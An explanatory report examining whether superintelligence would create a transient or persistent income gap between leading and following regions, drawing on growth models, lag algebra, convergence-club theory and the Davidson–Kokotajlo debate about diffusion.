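# Whether AI-Driven Divergence Between World Regions Would Be Transient or Persistent

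## What a temporary or a lasting gap would mean

Advanced artificial intelligence may transform some parts of the world before others. Forecasters and economists have two main views on what would then happen to the gap between them. One is that superintelligence would spread to every region soon after reaching the first, because software is easy to distribute and a capable enough system could install itself. The other is that the gap could last for decades or even permanently.

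The fear of a lasting gap draws on the Great Divergence, the 19th-century split in which industrialising countries pulled far ahead of the rest of the world in income. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, examines whether AI will cause a second one. It covers only AI that does some human tasks, because the growth from AI that does them all would make the world very different.

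That excluded case is at issue here. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the work people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking. The line between the two is thin because, as the Council of Economic Advisers points out, an AGI that did every human task at computer speed would already be superintelligent. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI that could stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months.

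The case for quick spread rests on what AI systems could do for themselves. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that AI which truly resembled "humans on a server" would spread "incredibly quickly". Patel borrows an observation from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes that skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into a new economy at once, and that AGI could do whatever they do. An AI worker could also read a firm's whole store of messages and files in minutes. This is a good argument about firms that already keep such files, but a weaker one about regions. Skilled migrants tend to move to rich countries, where the same skills earn more, which suggests that a worker's surroundings also matter.

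Even the companies that build AI expect some friction in its spread. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* summarises Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that adoption is fast but not infinitely fast, and that getting a model used still takes a good deal of selling. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) set OpenAI the goal of giving "everyone on Earth a personal AGI". They compare this with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, some forty years after the first public power stations opened, and concede that many of electricity's benefits reached people unevenly.

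*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that institutions constrain how each society receives AI, so AI already develops at different speeds, "a divergence likely to persist". Its examples are the European Union's strict AI law and China's binding rules. Different rules do not by themselves make one region poorer than another, so this claim needs evidence about income. *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), an article from the United Nations Development Programme, comes closer to providing that evidence. It accepts that AI can open shortcuts in education, health care and productivity, but expects gaps between nations to widen unless governments intervene, because many low-income countries still lack reliable electricity, broadband and basic digital skills.

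In this report, the leader is the region that has the most advanced AI first, and a follower is a region that gets it later. A gap between them is transient if it closes through the ordinary working of the economy, as firms sell abroad, rivals copy, workers learn and investors move in. It is not transient if it closes only because the leader collapses or someone organizes a special rescue. A gap is persistent if it stays the same or widens after the technology has had time to spread. By these definitions, UNDP predicts a persistent gap despite its hopeful tone, because it expects only deliberate action to close the gap.

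A gap could persist even if AI made no country poorer. Poor countries have lately been catching up with rich ones. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* dates this absolute convergence to the years since 2000, and the Council of Economic Advisers describes the last 25 years in much the same way. If AI merely stopped the catch-up, today's gaps would stay as they are.

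### What can diverge

Regions can differ in their access to the best AI models, in how much they use them, in income, and in control over resources such as land, energy and machines. They may converge in one of these respects but not in another.

UNDP puts the number of AI users at 1.2 billion after only three years, with nearly 70% of them in developing countries, where most people live. But in some high-income economies two people in three use AI tools, while in many low-income countries use remains close to 5%. Neither the user count nor these shares can show whether the gap is transient, because a low share three years into a technology's spread is consistent with a country catching up soon or never catching up.

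Regions can converge in AI use without converging in income. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, distinguishes AI use in general from productive use, meaning use in activities that generate money and so raise GDP. It predicts that the gap in productive use will stay open during a wave of AI-driven growth, even though Africa overtook the United States in adopting digital payments. A country where everybody chats with an AI but few firms have reorganised around one would have closed the gap in access but not the gap in income.

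The profits from a region's output can also go to owners elsewhere. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, describes American superintelligent systems directing German workers in German factories to build new kinds of robots. The robots are in Germany, and the German state can tax what they produce. A single American AI supplier could charge monopoly prices and take most of the profit, whereas competition between suppliers might leave most of it with the German firms.

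A region could also be rich without having much control. In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, argued that a company that alone had superintelligence would keep its best systems in-house and sell the second-best. Other countries might then earn a lot from labour, raw materials and taxes, but be unable to buy the technology that mattered most, such as the means to settle space. Kokotajlo likened foreign-owned robot factories to the mines, plantations and railroads that European colonisers built abroad, many of them through peaceful trade.

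### How a lag becomes a gap

People who expect fast diffusion often take it for granted that a short delay means a small gap. Some simple algebra shows otherwise.

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, supposed that the technology in actual use equals the best known technology of some years earlier. They were interested in education, which they thought shortened the delay, but the same reasoning fits two countries. Let the leader's income per person grow at a continuous rate g, so that at time t it is y(t) = y₀e^(gt). Let the follower retrace exactly the same path L years later, so that its income at time t is y₀e^(g(t − L)). Dividing one by the other gives

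**income ratio = e^(gL)**

The starting income and the date drop out, leaving only the growth rate multiplied by the lag. This product is the leader's growth during the time the follower takes to reach the leader's earlier income.

Suppose the leader grows at 2% a year, which the economist Robert Lucas gives as the approximate rate of the leading economies since the 19th century, and the follower trails by 45 years, a delay of the order that economists have measured for older technologies. Then gL is 0.9 and the leader is about 2.5 times as rich. Now suppose AI raises growth to 30% a year, the threshold above which Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls growth "explosive", and cuts the lag to three years. Then gL is again 0.9, and the ratio is again about 2.5. The technology has spread fifteen times faster and the gap is just as wide. (With yearly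 instead of continuous compounding the two ratios come to 2.4 and 2.2, which changes nothing of substance.)

| Leader's growth per year | Lag | Leader's income as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 years | 1.06 |
| 2% | 45 years | 2.5 |
| 30% | 3 years | 2.5 |
| 45% | 2 years | 2.5 |
| 200% | 6 months | 2.7 |
| 200% | 3 years | about 400 |

The 45% in the table is the growth rate that the Council of Economic Advisers takes from the economist Robin Hanson for a world in which AI does all human tasks. The 200% is a hundred times today's pace, the speed-up that Kokotajlo and Davidson assumed when they argued about diffusion in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. They were in effect arguing about whether the lag L falls as fast as the growth rate g rises. Kokotajlo argued that the engineers who reverse-engineer foreign products are human and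 work at human speed, however fast the leader is moving. If copying still takes three years after the speed-up, the ratio rises from a negligible 1.06 to 400. Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, because copying starts with more clues. If it speeds up both equally, the lag also shrinks a hundredfold and the ratio stays at 1.06.

Davidson, it turned out, had assumed that both sides had AI of similar quality, while Kokotajlo had assumed superintelligence on one side and unaided people, or much weaker AI, on the other. Kokotajlo agreed that if Germany, France and Brazil each had a superintelligent workforce, diffusion might well speed up almost in step with progress. Davidson allowed that a six-month delay during an intelligence explosion could be a bigger disadvantage than any China had faced against the United States in 70 years. How quickly followers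 catch up therefore depends a good deal on whether they can build or rent AI good enough to do the copying.

The formula also shows that a gap can widen even if the lag stays the same. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), the technical note behind the Coefficient Giving essay, models machines gradually taking over a long list of tasks as automation gets cheaper. In this model, the growth rate keeps rising while the lag between frontier economies and the rest stays fixed, so the income ratio must rise for as long as growth accelerates. With a ten-year lag, the ratio would be 1.2 at 2% growth, 2.7 at 10% and 20 at 30%.

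All of these are ratios, and the absolute gap can behave differently. If one country has $50,000 per person and another has $20,000, the ratio is 2.5 and the difference is $30,000. If both grow tenfold, which takes under nine years at 30% a year, the ratio is still 2.5 but the difference is $300,000. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. If the poorer country grows by 50%, to $30,000, while the richer grows by 30%, to $65,000, the ratio falls to about 2.2 and the difference rises to $35,000. Ratios are probably the better guide to which countries can outbid others for chips, land or influence.

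For living conditions, the length of the lag may matter more than whether the gap is temporary or lasting. A patient in a country three years behind waits three years for a cure that the leader already has, while a patient in a country 45 years behind most likely dies without it. The income ratio in the worked example is the same in both cases. Faster spread of technology would therefore be a large gain for followers even if it did not narrow the income gap.

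### When the gap closes, and when it does not

With steady growth and a fixed lag, the ratio between leader and follower stays constant, so the gap lasts as long as the growth does. If growth reaches a ceiling, for instance because the leader has found nearly all possible technology, the leader stops and the follower continues along the same path until it catches up. This takes as long as the lag, so a three-year lag closes in three years and a 45-year lag in 45. The view that divergence would be brief is therefore right in that a shorter lag lets the follower catch up sooner after the boom, even if faster growth during the boom cancels the narrowing that the shorter lag would bring.

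The result also holds when the follower does not copy the leader's path exactly. In a second model by Nelson and Phelps, the follower closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each year, and that share is larger in countries with more education. The gap settles at the frontier's growth rate divided by that share, so faster progress at the frontier means a wider gap. When progress stops, the gap shrinks towards zero for any country with even a little education. Forethought likewise concludes that other countries catch up once the leader hits the limits of technology, so even a very large lead is temporary.

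Nobody knows when such a ceiling would come, and there may be more than one. In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson suggested that improvement in AI software might stop first. Followers would then have equally good AI while the slower build-up of robots and factories continued for years. Kokotajlo expected the two to overlap, with the leader holding more than half of the world's useful industrial capacity by the time anyone else's AI was nearly as good.

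If there is a ceiling, a gap lasts only if the lag grows, the follower levels off lower than the leader, or the leader secures an irreversible advantage in the meantime. Growth models, the record of earlier technologies and episodes of exclusion mostly help estimate the length of the lag. Field trials and measurements of AI use help show where followers level off. The evidence on irreversible advantages is thinner and comes largely from scenarios and theoretical argument.

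A follower three years behind today may be three and a half years behind next year because the leader has cut off exports, its lead reinforces itself, or its products go out of date before anyone can copy them. If the lag grows by six months every year, the follower still advances at half speed and eventually reaches the ceiling. The gap is permanent only if the lag grows by a full year every year, because the follower then stands still. If the lag grows more slowly than that, the gap would eventually close, though this could take several generations.

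Past income ratios alone do not show whether a lag has grown. Coefficient Giving reports that Mali's income per head was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, although the benefits of industrial technology eventually reached the whole world. The 1800 figure is hard to reconcile with UNDP's statement that there was "almost no income gap" between regions that year, but both accounts say the gap widened greatly afterwards. At 2% growth, a ratio of 25 corresponds to a lag of about 160 years. Mali may have fallen further behind in time, the same lag may have produced a larger income ratio once Britain began to grow quickly, or Mali may not be following Britain's path at all.

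If Mali is not on Britain's path, waiting will not close the gap between them. Suppose a follower receives every new system on the day of its release, but its firms, schools and power grid let it get only half as much out of each one. The leader then stays twice as rich indefinitely, even though the follower has no delay in access. UNDP offers a small precedent in One Laptop per Child, which delivered computers to schools in poor countries. Without trained teachers, local content and reliable connections, the machines often went unused. Those who expect quick spread reply that AGI, unlike a laptop, could train teachers and plan a power grid. That reply is strong where a country lacks skills, but less convincing where its government does not want the technology, or where whoever controls the grid profits from leaving it as it is.

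A leader might use a temporary advantage to take something that followers can never get back. Forethought considers unclaimed resources such as the high seas, patents and above all solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth. If one country briefly produced 90% of world output, its share would normally fall as others caught up. But if it took 90% of the solar system's resources while it was ahead, its share would stay at 90% even after every other country had mastered the same technology. The leader would not have to claim a larger share of resources than its share of output, though Forethought thinks first-mover advantages might let it. Other states could see the danger coming and resist, and Forethought's essay does not cover military responses. A lead of three years would be enough, even over a follower that was not far behind, if large-scale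 building in space first became possible during those years.

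## Models of catching up, and how superintelligence would change them

A follower's lag depends on how quickly it can copy what the leader already has. In the 1950s the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron pointed out that backwardness has an advantage, because a laggard can adopt at once what the leader had to work out step by step. Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1995) built a growth model on this idea in *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth*. In their model, discoveries in the leading economies drive world growth, and followers catch up because copying is cheaper than inventing "over some range". Copying tends to become more expensive as followers catch up, which slows them down.

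The saving from imitation may be smaller than it sounds. Cerina and Manca report in *Catch me if you learn* that imitation cost between 40% and 90% as much as innovation in some US industries. Those imitators presumably had access to American engineers and suppliers, which a firm in a poor country would lack, so imitation might cost it more.

AI itself has been fairly easy to copy so far. Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest gives two examples. OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with a graph showing how performance rose with the computing spent on each answer. The announcement alone made it much easier for others to build similar systems. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques.

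### Lucas's model

In *Some Macroeconomics for the 21st Century* (2000), Robert Lucas treated the Great Divergence as a temporary effect of countries starting modern growth at different dates. Early starters pull ahead. The others start later, one by one, grow faster than the leader for a time, and eventually grow at the same rate.

Lucas (2007), in *Trade and the Diffusion of the Industrial Revolution*, fitted a modified version of the model to data. Let H be the leader's stock of productive knowledge and h the follower's, with income per person proportional to each. The leader grows at a constant rate μ, and the follower at

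**follower's growth rate = μ(H/h)^θ**

Lucas sets μ at 2% a year and θ, which measures how strongly knowledge spills across borders, at about 0.67. A country with 30% of American income, such as Poland, Uruguay or Mexico at the time, could then grow at about 4.5% a year. One with a tenth of American income could grow at more than 9% and would take about 56 years to reach half the American level.

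The rate μ appears in the follower's growth as well as the leader's, so when the leader grows faster, followers do too. If μ rose to 30%, a follower would climb from a tenth of the leader's level to half of it in less than four years. The model therefore assumes that copying speeds up as much as inventing, as Davidson did in arguing against Kokotajlo. Lucas's data cannot be used to test this assumption, because the leading economies grew at close to 2% throughout.

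The data show later starters growing faster. Britain and the Netherlands took more than 50 years to double income per person from $2,000 to $4,000 in 1990 dollars, while countries that reached $2,000 after 1950 took 10 to 20 years. But this comparison includes only countries that had reached $4,000 by 1990, so it excludes all of Africa.

Lucas also fitted the formula only to economies open to trade and treated the others as having failed to reach their potential. Even among the open economies, Indonesia, Sri Lanka, Malaysia and Thailand grew far more slowly than the formula implies. Lucas conceded that this is because the formula leaves out whether anyone in a poor and largely illiterate society can absorb the new technology.

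The idea has held up reasonably well as a forecast. *Converging to Convergence* tested it on the 25 years after the 1990s studies and confirmed that follower countries have been catching up since 2000, partly because they grew faster and partly because growth at the frontier slowed. AI would presumably reverse that slowdown.

Some of the narrowing also came from countries near the top falling back. *Convergence from Above* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, links some of these declines to banking trouble and to losing a place at the frontier. The catch-up is not secure either. According to Tribune's *World Bank warns 2020s could become a 'lost decade'* (2026), the World Bank fears that weak growth, debt and slowing investment are making it hard for many developing economies to narrow the gap.

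### Convergence clubs

Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes (2004), in *R&D, Implementation and Stagnation*, disagreed with Lucas. They found it more persuasive to see two centuries of divergence as the long run than as a transition. They also argued that technology does not transfer automatically. A country has to invest in mastering foreign technology and adapting it to local conditions, partly because much of the knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it as skill but have never written it down.

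In their model, a country's productivity rises each period by its absorptive capacity multiplied by its distance from the frontier. Absorptive capacity is the ability to put new technology to use. Distance helps, as Gerschenkron thought, because each borrowed technology is a bigger step up. But distance also wears absorptive capacity away. Schools and laboratories far behind the frontier train people less well, and a more advanced frontier takes more skill to master. In symbols,

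**absorptive capacity = c × a ÷ (1 + g)**

where a is the country's productivity as a share of the frontier's and g is the frontier's growth rate. The remaining term, c, is what Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes call competitiveness. It covers schooling, the incentives to save and innovate, institutions and geography.

If c is greater than g, the country ends up growing as fast as the frontier from a fixed distance behind, with a = (1 + g)(1 − g/c). If c is less than g, the country grows at the rate c for ever, and its income shrinks towards zero relative to the leader's. Take a country whose c is 4% per period:

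| Frontier's growth per period | Country's long-run growth | Country's long-run productivity, as a share of the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 51% |
| 3% | 3% | 26% |
| 5% | 4% | falls towards zero |

In the bottom row the country grows twice as fast as in the top row, yet it falls behind without limit.

For Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes, the shock was the rise of organised research in the 19th century, a new method of inventing that only countries above a certain level of skill could use. Since the required level rises with the frontier, countries fall into three clubs. Those able to do research keep their place relative to the leader. A middle group keeps adapting foreign technology and ends up growing at the leader's rate, but further behind than before. The rest grow more slowly than the leader indefinitely.

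A country just short of the required skill has a limited time to reach it. After that, even adopting the leader's policies and institutions would not be enough, and the country would need a "big push" to rebuild its absorptive capacity. This is a worrying precedent for AI because AI would be another new method of inventing.

Stoellinger (2023) looked for such clubs in growth data, allowing the strength of catch-up to vary with a country's human capital. The data showed two thresholds, which divide countries into three groups, and catch-up was strongest in the middle group, which can imitate but not lead. This fits the club model. The convergence since 2000 is at most weak evidence against the model, because *Converging to Convergence* also records large improvements in human capital, policies and institutions over the same period, which would have raised c.

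### What superintelligence would do to absorptive capacity

The two models give different results when the frontier suddenly speeds up. In Lucas's model, followers speed up in proportion, but in the club model they fall further behind unless c also rises. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes found that if c rises by the same factor as g, as it did in the countries that took up organised research, followers' productivity relative to the leader's does not change in the long run. The equivalent today would be a follower whose firms could use AI as good as the leader's to copy and invent technology.

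Superintelligence might improve poor countries' prospects because it could break the link between a country's distance from the technological frontier and its people's skills. In the club model, a country far behind the frontier trains people badly because its teachers and laboratories are also behind. An AI tutor or engineer working over a network would be as good in Bamako as in Boston.

If the skills available in every country kept pace with the frontier, absorptive capacity would no longer shrink with distance from the frontier. The model would become the Nelson and Phelps model, in which a follower closes a fixed share of its remaining gap each period. No country would stagnate relative to the frontier, however poor it started.

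A gap in levels would remain. A country that brings a tenth of its industries up to the frontier each year, while the frontier grows at 2%, settles at 85% of frontier productivity. If the frontier grows at 30%, the same country settles at about a third. To get back to 85%, it would have to bring more than half of its industries up to the frontier each year.

AI could do much of that upgrading. Once a model exists, its owner can copy it onto more machines or serve it from a data centre abroad. The AI could translate the manuals, redesign a process for local materials, plan the maintenance and train the staff in their own language. A poor country used to need a supply of engineers before any of this could start. Lucas asked who would absorb the technology. Optimists answer that the AI would, and field trials in places short of skilled staff have begun to test this idea in a limited way.

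But c also includes things that an AI engineer cannot supply, such as secure contracts and property rights. A firm that knows how to build a better mill will not build one if it expects an official to seize it.

The optimists' argument about know-how would also apply to infrastructure if robots could build roads, power lines and more robots, because a follower would then need only a first batch. But a country that starts with a tenth as many robots per person as the leader is 3.3 doublings behind, and it stays at a tenth as long as both stocks double at the same pace. The gap would close only if the follower's robots multiplied faster than the leader's or someone sent the follower more of them.

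### Whether AI would go where the factories are

Davidson's explicitly speculative essay for Forethought gives a commercial reason why companies might do so. After AGI, the leader would have abundant cognitive labor, which is most valuable when combined with physical labor, machines and raw materials. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so most of the world's workers and factories are elsewhere, and American AI companies would compete fiercely for business there.

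In Davidson's German example, American AI systems use Germany's existing factories because that is quicker than rebuilding them in America. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if the United States has a big lead in AI. The pattern would also sustain itself, since robots made around the world would make the next generation of robots around the world.

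The US government could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose a lot of revenue, and perhaps their customers, to Chinese competitors. Davidson thinks blocking diffusion would take a large, well-coordinated effort, and that a leader who managed it might outgrow the rest of the world.

All this is more reassuring for Germany than for Mali. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes left trade and investment out of their main model, but suspected that both would hurt lagging countries. Capital tends to leave backward areas for the frontier, and imports of advanced products discourage less prepared countries from learning to make them. A poor country with copper or empty, sunny land might well attract AI-run investment, but local workers and firms would learn little from an automated mine or solar farm.

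Kokotajlo accepted that the leader would make and sell things abroad, but expected the knowledge behind them to stay in the leader's own country. Technology has usually leaked through people, who talk, change jobs and sometimes spy. Once AIs do the research, no human holds the important secrets, and a foreign government cannot plant a human spy among the AIs in a data centre. Kokotajlo also thought it would be easier to stop AIs from leaking secrets than to stop a whole industry of people, and that a leader deep into an intelligence explosion would be very hard to hack.

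Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but doubted that they had ever caused more than a small part of diffusion. Selling products and publishing results probably mattered more, as with o1, though Davidson allowed that AI might be an exception. Lucas's evidence on older technologies is consistent with this, since the countries that caught up were mostly open to trade. But open countries also tended to have other good policies, so trade may not fully explain why they caught up.

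If sales are the main channel for catching up, a lot depends on who is selling. Davidson considered a single American project that had invented the new products itself, so it would have a strong incentive to stop German customers from using its AI to copy those products. A project that sold access to its AI but left the inventing to others would gladly sell to German copiers too.

Falling back on a rival's AI might not help. Davidson estimated that, in a fast intelligence explosion, being six months behind the leader could mean having a millionth of its effective computing power. That is perhaps like facing a thousand times as many researchers who are also much smarter and think four times as fast.

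Companies that already own something essential would have some bargaining power. ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips and has a near-monopoly on them. Davidson suggested that ASML could turn down a poor offer from the leader, wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo expected a superintelligence to overcome this bargaining power, for instance by buying the company, bribing its staff to leave or paying its suppliers to equip a competitor.

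Davidson answered that much of ASML's knowledge is in people's heads or on computers with no internet connection, and that its factories took many years of suppliers' output to build. Replacing them would take even a superintelligent rival many months. But Davidson conceded that waiting would be useless if the leader kept everyone else from building superintelligence for years, perhaps by sabotage, and called this Kokotajlo's strongest argument. Having factories and materials spread widely seems to protect followers mainly while they can choose between sellers.

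### Power, permits and consent

Bringing a technology to a new country takes several steps, and AI would shorten some of them much more than others. In an invented example, a new kind of factory reaches a follower after four years of copying, adapting and training, one year of waiting for permits and two years of construction. AI cuts the four years to almost nothing and robots halve the construction time, but the permits still take a year, so the lag falls from seven years to two. If the leader's growth has meanwhile risen from 2% to 30%, compounded continuously, the income ratio e^(gL) still rises from e^0.14, or 1.15, to e^0.6, or 1.8. In general, the steps that AI cannot speed up account for most of the gap in a fast-growing world.

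A village, for example, needs very little electricity to consult an AI in a distant data centre. Smelting, refrigeration and fleets of robots need a lot of it locally, which requires power stations, lines and transformers. A superintelligence could design the grid quickly, but somebody would still have to make the transformers, and rich customers would probably get them first.

The length of that stage is very uncertain. Davidson thinks that physical infrastructure could eventually double in weeks, but found it hard to know whether doubling times would drop below three months soon after an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo estimated a chance of between 5% and 50% that superintelligent systems would go from research to working nanobots in under three months. If they did, construction would hardly delay anyone with access to the nanobots.

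Permits are harder to speed up because they depend on what people are willing to allow. A town could still reject a project even if an AI completed the application in seconds and answered every objection at the hearing.

Countries can keep their economies closed for a long time. Of the 112 countries in Lucas's data, only 39 counted as open between 1960 and 2000. The test for openness was lenient enough that Japan and South Korea passed, though both protected their industries heavily. A country failed if it had, for example, a black market in currency, a state board that bought up export crops, or a socialist economy.

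Lucas also compares Italy, Spain and Portugal with Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Uruguay. The two groups had similar cultures and, in 1950, similar incomes. The southern Europeans then shared in the European Union's prosperity while the South Americans, apart from Chile, stayed protectionist, and the two groups steadily diverged. Lucas calls the comparison only suggestive, and economists dispute how much trade policy explains such differences. Still, because the groups started out so alike, a lack of people able to absorb technology does not obviously explain the divergence.

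Larger gains from catching up might change governments' minds sooner. By Lucas's formula, a country with a third of the leader's income can grow at about 4% a year when the leader grows at 2%, and at more than 60% when the leader grows at 30%. Few governments would find it easy to turn that down. But accepting it would mean letting foreign AI systems far cleverer than their own officials run much of the economy, which is a serious reason to hesitate.

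### Adoption as the speed limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard frictions like these as normal for any powerful technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and adoption. They argue that adoption moves only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can change, so the economic effects of AI will take decades. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. On this view, a hospital that receives a much better model tomorrow still has to redesign its procedures, settle who is liable for errors and persuade its doctors to use the model. They also doubt that greater intelligence alone would bring the power that forecasts of superintelligence assume.

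Slow adoption would hold back the leader too. If American hospitals and power companies needed 20 years to absorb AI, the American economy could hardly grow at 30% a year over that period, so a follower's lag of a few years would mean a much smaller gap in output. Obstacles to adoption widen the gap only where they are worse in the follower than in the leader. Shortages of electricity and skills probably are worse in most poor countries. It is less clear that permitting is, and a middle-income country that builds quickly might overtake a leader that does not.

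The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people had to learn to use every earlier technology, whereas an AI that could do a whole job would do the learning itself. Its adoption also would not depend on existing firms reorganising, because entrepreneurs could start new firms staffed by AI from the first day and take customers from firms that had not changed. Patel's comparison of AGI with skilled immigrants rests on the same idea.

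This reply works well where newcomers are free to enter. An AI-run software house or design studio could serve customers in almost any country within weeks. But hospitals, banks, railways and power grids need licences and often land, and the incumbents who would lose from new competition usually have some say in who gets them.

Economists have modelled countries in which local interests block foreign technology in this way. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes point out that such countries still grow as fast as the leader in the long run, but from a lower level. A country that let AI into its software industry but kept it out of its hospitals and power grid would probably end up in that position, and would stay there as long as the protection lasted.

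## Models in which an early lead grows

A gap can open between two regions even if both get the same technology at the same time. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) models a rich region and a poor one that differ only in overall productivity. Both use workers, ordinary capital such as buildings, and "robots", meaning any AI or machine that can replace a worker. Income per person in the poor region starts at a fifteenth of that in the rich region, which is the ratio between low-income countries and the United States. Robots initially account for 4% of the rich region's income. Alonso and colleagues then double the productivity of robots in both regions.

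The result depends on how readily firms replace workers with robots when wages are high. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the model,

**robots per worker, rich ÷ poor = (wage, rich ÷ poor)^σ**

If wages are ten times as high in the rich region, firms there use ten times as many robots per worker when σ is 1, and a thousand times as many when σ is 3. When σ is 1, robots have the same share of income in both regions, and both gain equally. When σ is 3, the rich region's output eventually rises by about 39% and the poor region's by much less, because replacing a low-paid worker with a robot saves little money.

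Data on industrial robots give some support for a σ above 1. Across 43 countries in 2010, 1% higher wages were associated with about 1.65% more robots per manufacturing worker. But robots soon spread to countries with lower wages. Middle-income countries' share of the world's industrial robots rose from about 5% in 2010 to almost 24% in 2016, largely because of China.

Cross-border investment sets the poor region back further at first. Robots yield the highest returns where wages are high, so savers in the poor region lend to the rich one. With σ at 3, the poor region's output falls for a time and its wages take longer to recover. Its savers eventually earn enough interest for the region to consume more than it produces. Closing the border to capital prevents most of the slump but also forfeits the interest. Few people in poor countries have savings to lend abroad, so most would probably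 suffer the slump without sharing in the interest.

In a version with two goods and two kinds of worker, the poor region can do even worse, and its output can end up permanently lower than before if σ is high. Robots replace mainly unskilled workers, which lowers the price of the goods that the poor region exports.

If AGI undercut even the lowest wages, cheap labour would no longer delay automation in poor countries. But a shortage of workers would no longer limit investment in rich countries either, so investors could keep adding machines wherever each machine produced most. In this model that is the rich region, because its overall productivity is higher. Cheap AI would then help the poor region catch up only if it also fixed whatever keeps productivity low there.

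### Who loses when labour gets cheap

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) reach a similar conclusion with a simpler model in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*. In it, a poor country exports labour-intensive goods, such as textiles, and rich countries combine them with capital. An innovation then lets machines take over part of the work. World output rises, which increases the demand for labour, but labour's share of that output falls.

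If workers worldwide earn 60 out of a world output of 100, and automation raises output to 110 but cuts labour's share from 60% to 50%, their earnings fall to 55. A country that has only labour to sell becomes poorer, although the world is 10% richer. Within one country, the government could tax the winners and compensate the losers. No government can do that across borders, and Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that voters in the winning countries would want it. The same reasoning applies to an oil exporter if AI makes it possible to use less oil.

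Outcomes may be better in the long run. More productive machines encourage people to build more of them, and if only labour is scarce, this eventually pushes wages above where they started. If land or minerals are scarce too, their owners may take the gains instead. When machines can replace workers perfectly, which is the case closest to AGI, the owners of natural resources get all the long-run gains from higher productivity. A poor country with large mineral deposits could then do very well, while one that depends on garment exports would not.

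*What will AI do to global inequality* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the opposite assumption, that AI replaces skilled workers. Their wages then fall towards those of unskilled workers, and because rich countries have more skilled workers, average wages in rich and poor countries converge. But the essay also assumes that people in rich countries own 80% of the AI and collect most of the profits, so incomes still diverge. To keep the gap from widening, poor countries would need about two-thirds of the profits from AI, but they now own a low single-digit percentage of the world's AI capital.

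The two-thirds figure depends on the numbers chosen for the model, and the essay attributes all of global inequality to skills, which probably explain only about half of it. The profits also depend on weak competition. If many companies sold equally good AI, its price would fall to roughly the cost of electricity, and users would keep the gains. AGI would replace skilled and unskilled workers alike, so ownership and competition would probably matter more in the end than which workers it replaced first.

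Alonso and colleagues wrote their paper at the International Monetary Fund, whose economists have since built more detailed models. They disagree about how long a gap would last. In *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026), it is temporary but may last a long time. Advanced economies adopt AI first and grow at once, while poorer ones adopt it later and grow more slowly in the meantime because capital becomes more expensive. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) also finds that AI widens inequality between countries, which differ in their industries, preparedness, and access to data and technology. Cerutti and colleagues expect low-income countries to keep gaining less even if their preparedness and access improve. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) recommends making AI cheaper to learn and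 use in weaker economies, as well as easier to get.

These findings do not carry over easily to superintelligence. In the model by Che and colleagues, for example, skilled workers gain most because AI makes them more productive, but an AI that could do their jobs alone would hardly have that effect.

### Davidson's argument from superexponential growth

Davidson's essay for Forethought argues that a lead might grow for a different reason, because larger economies might grow faster. At present, countries of very different sizes can grow at similar rates, so their relative sizes stay much the same. After AGI, a country could use its output to build more AI and robots, whose labour would produce more output. Davidson thinks growth would then become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself would keep rising. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up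 growth much.

Davidson illustrates the argument with the equation

**Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)**

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The equation describes an economy whose growth rate is always k times its current output, so a country twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one country starts with an output of 100 and grows at 3% a year, which makes k 0.0003. A country with an output of 50 then starts at 1.5%.

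| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 20 | 250 | 71 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 91 | 11 |
| 33 | 10,000 | 99 | 101 |

Four months later the larger country's output would be infinite, which is impossible, so the equation can hold only until growth reaches a physical limit. Nearly all of the divergence comes in the last few years, when growth is extremely fast. Davidson accepts that one country could come to dominate world output only if output eventually doubled at least every couple of years, but considers growth that fast plausible.

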